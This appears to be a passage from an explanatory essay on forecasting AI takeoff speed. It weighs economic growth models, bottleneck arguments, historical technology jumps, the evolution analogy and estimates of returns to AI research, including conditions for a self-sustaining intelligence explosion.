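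Roodman replied in the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth was proportional to output, a $B$ of exactly 1. A value of 0.55 still leads to an explosion. But Roodman accepted that growth may speed up in episodes, and put significant weight on the possibility that all such episodes are in the past. He also said the data were so bad that elaborate statistics might be no more informative than verbal argument.

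One of Kremer's tests, which depends less on world totals, compares five regions that had no contact with one another after the last ice age. Davidson reports that the regions' ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. Chance alone would produce a perfect match one time in 120. Eurasia, the largest region, may also have started with better plants and animals for farming, so population may not be the whole reason. The test is decent evidence that more people produce more ideas, but it doesn't measure how fast growth accelerated worldwide.

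### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

Economists who doubt the explosion mostly accept that the feedback could return. Their objection is that a few tasks that machines can't do could hold back all the others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks *weak links*. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share $s$ of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

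$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at about a third of GDP. With their preferred $\sigma$ of 0.3, automating all of it perfectly raises output by only about 19%. The gain is 50% with a $\sigma$ of 0.5, and output rises 3.4-fold with a $\sigma$ of 0.75.

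They then let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. The forecast depends on which past they use as the analogue:

| Machines improve as fast as they did in | Growth forecast |
|---|---|
| The whole US private sector | 2.5% a year by 2075; incomes 13% above the old trend in 2060 |
| The computer industry | Over 6% a year by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |

In the second case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But that simulation begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the historical US rate, so its dates look too early. The first case also has a weakness, because Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a measurement they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines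 improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The whole-economy version also shows that growth figures may be of little help in predicting later growth. Jones and Tonetti ran it three times, with machines eventually doing every task, nearly every task, or all but 3% of tasks. Growth explodes in the first run and ends up very slow in the last, but the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years.

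Other recent models produce faster takeoffs. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulation in which AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. In the paper's model, bottlenecks don't prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. Jones and Tonetti also get an explosion once the last weak link is gone. The two papers therefore differ mainly over how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks, and we can't settle that from past growth.

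Growth also depends on which kind of work AI automates. Trammell and Korinek review the economic literature and conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth. Automating research alone might not do so. The superhuman AI researcher that some forecasters expect in 2027 might therefore not restore the old feedback unless machines can also build factories and power stations.

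Adoption may be slow even when the technology works. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology", like electricity, that will change the economy over decades as people and institutions adapt. Jones and Tonetti mention two forecasts that fit this view. In one, AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. In the other, which redoes the calculation with different data, it adds 0.7. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

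Davidson accepts that regulation, scarce materials and slow physical experiments could each prevent 30% growth. But he argues that there would be huge incentives to remove such obstacles, and that only one country would need to do so. China averaged 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, though by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. Davidson puts the chance that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth below 50%, but says he had spent very little time on the question.

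The normal-technology view fits every technology since 1880, including computers. But people still had to do much of the work throughout that period, so these cases are good evidence about AI that assists workers but weaker evidence about AI that replaces them.

### A forecast from two regimes

A forecaster who can't tell which regime will hold can give each a probability, as Davidson did in 2021. He put the chance that capable enough AI would arrive in time to cause explosive growth by 2100 at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause such growth at more than one in three. Multiplying the two gives a chance of more than 10% that AI will cause explosive growth by 2100.

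The first of those probabilities now looks low, given how fast AI has improved. Raising it to 90% and leaving the second at one in three gives an overall probability of 30%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the feedback would overcome the bottlenecks, so evidence about automation outside software would improve this forecast more than another revision of AI timelines.

Suppose that in the ten years after AI becomes able to do nearly all work, output grows by 30% a year if the feedback returns at machine speed and by 2.5% a year otherwise. Output would then multiply by 13.8 in the first case and by 1.28 in the second.

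| Probability that the feedback returns | Average growth rate (% a year) | Median output after ten years (start = 1) | Average output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 | 1.28 | 1.91 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 1.28 | 3.78 |
| 60% | 19.0 | 13.8 | 8.78 |

If the faster growth regime has a 20% probability, the average growth rate is 8%, which neither regime produces. Compounding 8% for ten years multiplies output by 2.2, but the average outcome is a multiple of 3.8 and the most likely is 1.28. The forecaster should report both outcomes and their probabilities, as with the two doubling times for AI's time horizon.

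The example leaves out intermediate outcomes, such as the 10% growth in Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry case. A fuller forecast would give that outcome its own probability, since partial automation could last for decades.

### Output may lag behind capability

GWP may also be the wrong thing to forecast. A new technology raises GWP only after companies have built, sold and installed it, so AI could become extremely capable before growth changes. Suppose an automated part of the economy doubles every year but starts at 0.1% of world output. In its first year it adds about 0.1 percentage points to growth, too little to notice among ordinary fluctuations. Even if the rest of the economy doesn't grow, the automated part takes between six and seven years to reach 10% of output, and only then adds about 10 points.

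Dangerous uses of AI could come before growth speeds up across the whole economy. In an earlier version of his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its risks sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system. Political power can also shift before output does. European states ruled most of the Americas by 1700, well before world growth picked up in the 19th century.

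The economy could also take off first. Cheap, limited AI could raise output for years before any system matched people at research or strategy. GWP would then show a takeoff while AI capability was still rising gradually.

Company revenue could give an earlier signal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models a loop in which better AI raises output, and output pays for the compute that makes AI better. Output can be either world GDP or the revenue of one AI company. The company-level loop is already operating, and it could speed up capability without much effect on the wider economy. A forecaster concerned with wages or tax revenue should still forecast GWP, but one concerned with security needs a separate forecast of capability. Under Christiano's definition, a takeoff could count as slow even if the dangerous period ended before output began to accelerate.

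## Takeoff speeds from technological jumps, evolution and research returns

World output may lag years behind what AI can do, so forecasters also look for past cases in which an ability itself rose quickly. They have used sudden jumps in older technologies, the evolution of human intelligence, and records of how much progress a given amount of research produces. As with any other case, forecasters need to check how each one got into the case library, which driver connects it to AI, and whether that driver still works as it did.

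### Jumps in past technologies

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated in 2020, the size of a jump is the time the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same progress, minus the time that actually passed:

$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

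Suppose a measure stands at 600 and is rising by 2 a year, and five years later an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years.

The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke an established trend. They found that ten events produced 14 large, robust jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one such jump. Nuclear weapons, for example, raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of earlier progress.

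The 32% is probably much too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for trends with jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes gathering about 90 suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching for graphs that looked abrupt. The earlier formula for missing failures can be applied to the smooth trends this search missed. If a smooth trend was a quarter as likely as a jumpy one to enter the survey, the true rate is about 10%, and if it was a tenth as likely, the rate is about 4%.

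*A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives a rate of 8%. The survey may have missed some jumps because it covered only short periods for some trends.

Even a corrected rate doesn't directly give the chance of a jump in AI, because it covers a trend's whole recorded history, which can run to centuries. AI Impacts also found an average of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, and that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. The yearly figure implies a 1% chance in ten years. If 50 major AI models are released in that time and each counts as a data point, the 1.4% figure implies a 51% chance. The yearly figure is the better guide, because data points in the survey were often years apart, while AI models arrive every few weeks. But AI also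 changes more in a year than most of these technologies did, so 1% could be too low.

A hundred-year threshold is also a poor fit for a field that moves this fast. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, its models gained about 15.5 points a year before the recent acceleration. At that rate, a hundred-year jump would be 1,550 points, and a three-year jump would be about 47 points, roughly twice the gap between GPT-4o and o3. A three-year jump could matter enormously for takeoff, but the survey would exclude it because it covered only jumps of more than ten years.

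The survey is more useful for showing where jumps tend to occur. AI Impacts sorted its trends by how closely each measured what people were trying to achieve:

| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 11 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of a product, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 0 |
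| Other | 8 | 1 |

If the trends were independent and the kind of measure made no difference, a split as uneven as 11 of 16 against none of 6 would occur less than 1% of the time. But the trends aren't independent. For example, two early pyramids caused jumps in every trend for the height of structures. Still, the pattern makes sense, because when many people work to improve the same measure, they tend to take each small gain as soon as they can, which leaves fewer large gains to come from a single invention.

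How likely an AI ability is to jump suddenly therefore depends on how directly developers are working on it. They have trained models on coding for years, so a sudden jump is less likely there than in an ability that nobody has been measuring.

### What human evolution can show

A long argument about evolution centres on the same driver. Christiano expects a gradual takeoff because developers will probably build a slightly worse AI before an extremely capable one, and he thinks the slightly worse AI would already change the world almost as much. Humans and chimpanzees look like a counterexample. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains and similar in design, yet chimpanzees have had far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world.

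In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated what this case implies. Yudkowsky argued that evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so a small change in design must have been enough to make humans capable in many new areas at once. The brain that evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals could eventually do metallurgy and nuclear physics, which our ancestors never needed. If such a change exists, AI developers might also come across it, and the system just before it would give little warning of the new abilities.

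Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for those abilities. In a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes, he writes that a chimpanzee's daily tasks have little to do with technology, science or accumulated culture. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore go unused for millions of years. Developers want AI to be useful, so they should find such changes early and adopt them one by one. On this view, evolution resembles the features in AI Impacts' survey, and AI development resembles the measures of performance.

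Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. It gives a reason AI might follow a different curve from evolution, but doesn't show that the new curve is smooth. He accepted that progress towards general ability should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for it.

Events since 2021 favour Christiano's view so far. Language models have become useful in many fields while still failing at ordinary tasks in each of them, an intermediate stage with no equivalent in chimpanzees. The threefold difference in brain size between chimpanzees and humans is also small compared with the steps developers have taken. A model three times as large, trained on three times as much data, takes about nine times the compute, whereas early generations of GPT each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. None of those steps produced a change like the one from chimpanzee to human,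 though a threshold could still lie further on.

Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects a related argument. Evolution produced human minds, whose abilities then grew far faster than evolution could improve them. Some people expect training to produce something similar inside an AI, which would then gain abilities faster than training could add them. An important difference is that much of humanity's sudden progress came from passing knowledge between generations, whereas language models learn from humanity's accumulated writing from the start.

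Human evolution is a single case, so it can prove that something is possible but not show how often it happens. Even Hanson's growth modes had two transitions to compare. The human case is also not a random draw, since only a species with these abilities could ask the question. A fair set of cases would include every lineage whose brain grew, and most of those never developed technology.

Christiano also pointed out that the prior probability of his explanation limits how much the case should change anyone's mind. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to the view that intelligence always comes in sudden jumps, and thinks that if it doesn't, there was still a 50% chance that evolution would produce the human jump because it was selecting for different things. The jump is then at most twice as likely on the first view, so the forecaster should raise the 20% to at most 33%. A forecaster who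 finds Christiano's explanation less plausible should move further. None of this gives a speed in months or years, because evolution and AI development run on different timescales.

### When research speeds itself up

Forecasters can estimate takeoff speed from records of research. The *return to research*, $r$, is the number of times that output doubles when research effort doubles. Output here means the efficiency of AI software, which includes algorithms and data but not chips. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), the simplest estimate of $r$ is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, $r$ is 2.

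Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the remaining improvements are harder to find, so keeping the same pace takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort. If $r$ is 2, the effort needed rises by a factor of 1.4 while the effort available doubles, so the next doubling comes sooner. If $r$ is 0.5, the effort needed quadruples and progress slows. Progress therefore accelerates only if $r$ is above 1.

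Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give the ratio of each doubling time to the one before it:

$$\frac{\text{next doubling time}}{\text{last doubling time}} = 2^{\,p(1/r - 1)}$$

Here $p$ measures how much the pace rises when more researchers work at once. With $p = 0.5$ and a first doubling time of 12 weeks, the doubling time after ten more doublings is about 7 weeks if $r$ is 1.2, and more than two years if $r$ is 0.6.

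Evidence from past software fields is mixed, and estimates depend heavily on how researchers measure effort. The image-recognition study that Davidson and Cotra used implies an $r$ of about 5.5 if effort means all AI research. If effort means only image-recognition research, and that research had grown eightfold, $r$ would be 1.8. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that measures of effort often fail to predict progress better than a model in which effort has no effect. Efficiency is also hard to reduce to one number, because an improvement can save more compute on large problems than on small ones.

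Davidson and Houlden put $r$ between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance that it is above 1. They adjusted for limited chips and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. They spread probability evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, so the 60% depends almost entirely on the range's two ends. If the lower end were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the chance would be 44%.

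They give about a 60% chance that fully automated research would fit more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. The three-year figure depends at least as much on another guess, that automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They also assume that software has driven half of recent progress, so a year at the median initial speed would bring four years of progress even if $r$ were exactly 1. The ten-year figure depends more on $r$ staying high and on how far software is from its physical limits.

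### Whether experiments need more chips

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a shortage of chips could stop the acceleration even if AI supplied unlimited thinking. As with weak links in the economy, the size of the effect depends on $\sigma$, which here is how easily more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. The table shows what happens if the supply of researchers grows a hundredfold and the number of chips for experiments stays the same, assuming that the two count equally at the start.

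| $\sigma$ | Increase in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 35 times |

Davidson and Houlden assume a $\sigma$ of 1. Below 1, effective effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated $\sigma$ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and chips between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. That gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58, so thinking and computing look like good substitutes. But experiments on the latest models became more expensive as the models grew. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing with the number of such experiments a company could run, their estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model,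 but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

The 27 yearly observations come from only four companies and can't establish which version is right. The second estimate also relies on a single report that OpenAI's research computing was a third of its training computing. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year, so the number of large experiments never changed in their data. Josh You has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The definitions may differ, but a gap that large makes the ratio hard to trust.

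Chips could also hold back progress at the training stage. Some better algorithms save compute only in large models, so a company that discovered many of them without getting more chips might be unable to use them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves these chip bottlenecks out of its model. It distinguishes progress that allows more AI work per chip from progress that lets AI do tasks that only people could do before. As long as some essential research tasks still need people, running more copies of the AI helps less and less.

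### How close the feedback is to sustaining itself

METR's July 2026 note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* concludes that none of the evidence for these bottlenecks is overwhelming, and that METR can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper gives a condition for one that would continue without any growth in staff or chips:

$$r \times e \times 6.5 > 1$$

- $r$ is the return to research, with chips counted as part of research effort. This makes it a different quantity from Davidson and Houlden's $r$, which covers only the contribution of researchers.
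- $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point.
- 6.5 is roughly how many ECI points a model gains when efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7.

The economists set $r$ at 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. Each ECI point must then raise research effort by at least 15%. They estimated that each point actually raises it by about 9%, based on Anthropic staff who thought AI had made them four times as productive while the company's models gained 16 points. The fourfold figure is probably too high. METR's *Notes* include an argument that Anthropic's code output implies more than a twofold increase, and a twofold increase would give only 4% per point.

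The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It falls if software efficiency has grown faster than threefold a year:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | $r$ | Required increase in research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The sixfold gain is Epoch AI's estimate, and the paper also cites an estimate of tenfold. With either estimate, the economists' 9% would be at or above the threshold. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, which would lower $r$ unless progress sped up to match. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

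Measured progress can't settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid without such feedback. The recent speed-up at Anthropic could therefore have happened with or without self-amplifying feedback.

Even real feedback might produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduced that part's compute to zero, overall efficiency would double, and then the gains would stop. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) describe research in which AI makes only the easiest improvements, like robots that help pick apples but take only the low-hanging ones.

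### What the pace of discovery shows

If AI were speeding up research in general, discoveries should be arriving faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries since January 2026.

Reported security flaws rose most sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 39 by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. Such counts overstate the gain somewhat. In the data-transfer tool cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws linked to AI were low-severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Progress in mathematics had probably accelerated too. By August, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists.

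METR found no clear acceleration in the seven series that track improvements in algorithms, which are the closest of its series to AI research. They cover the chess program Stockfish and a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, among others. Five of the contest's record times came from AI, but they account for a fairly small share of the progress.

This is some evidence against strong feedback, but seven months is a short time for such sparse records. One of the seven records is updated only once a year, and another hadn't changed since October 2023. AI companies also have good reasons to keep their best algorithms secret, so the discoveries that matter most for takeoff are the least likely to appear in public data. METR suggests that people may have spent more on finding security flaws than on finding better algorithms. If so, the difference between fields is weak evidence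 of what AI could do for algorithms with the same spending.

The effective numbers in this table are rough upper limits.

| Kind of case | What it implies about takeoff | Effective number of cases | Evidence that would change its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps in past technologies | Jumps worth a century of earlier progress are rare, especially in abilities that developers are working to improve | About 21 areas | A random sample of trends, or a count of jumps worth 2 to 10 years in fast-moving fields |
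| Human evolution | A small change in design can bring many new abilities at once | 1 | An AI that gains many unrelated abilities from one small change would raise it; continued gradual progress would lower it |
| Returns to research | Progress could feed on itself once AI does most research, but the feedback may still be too weak | 4 companies and a few software fields | Company data on how much each new model speeds up research, or experiments that vary staff and chips separately |
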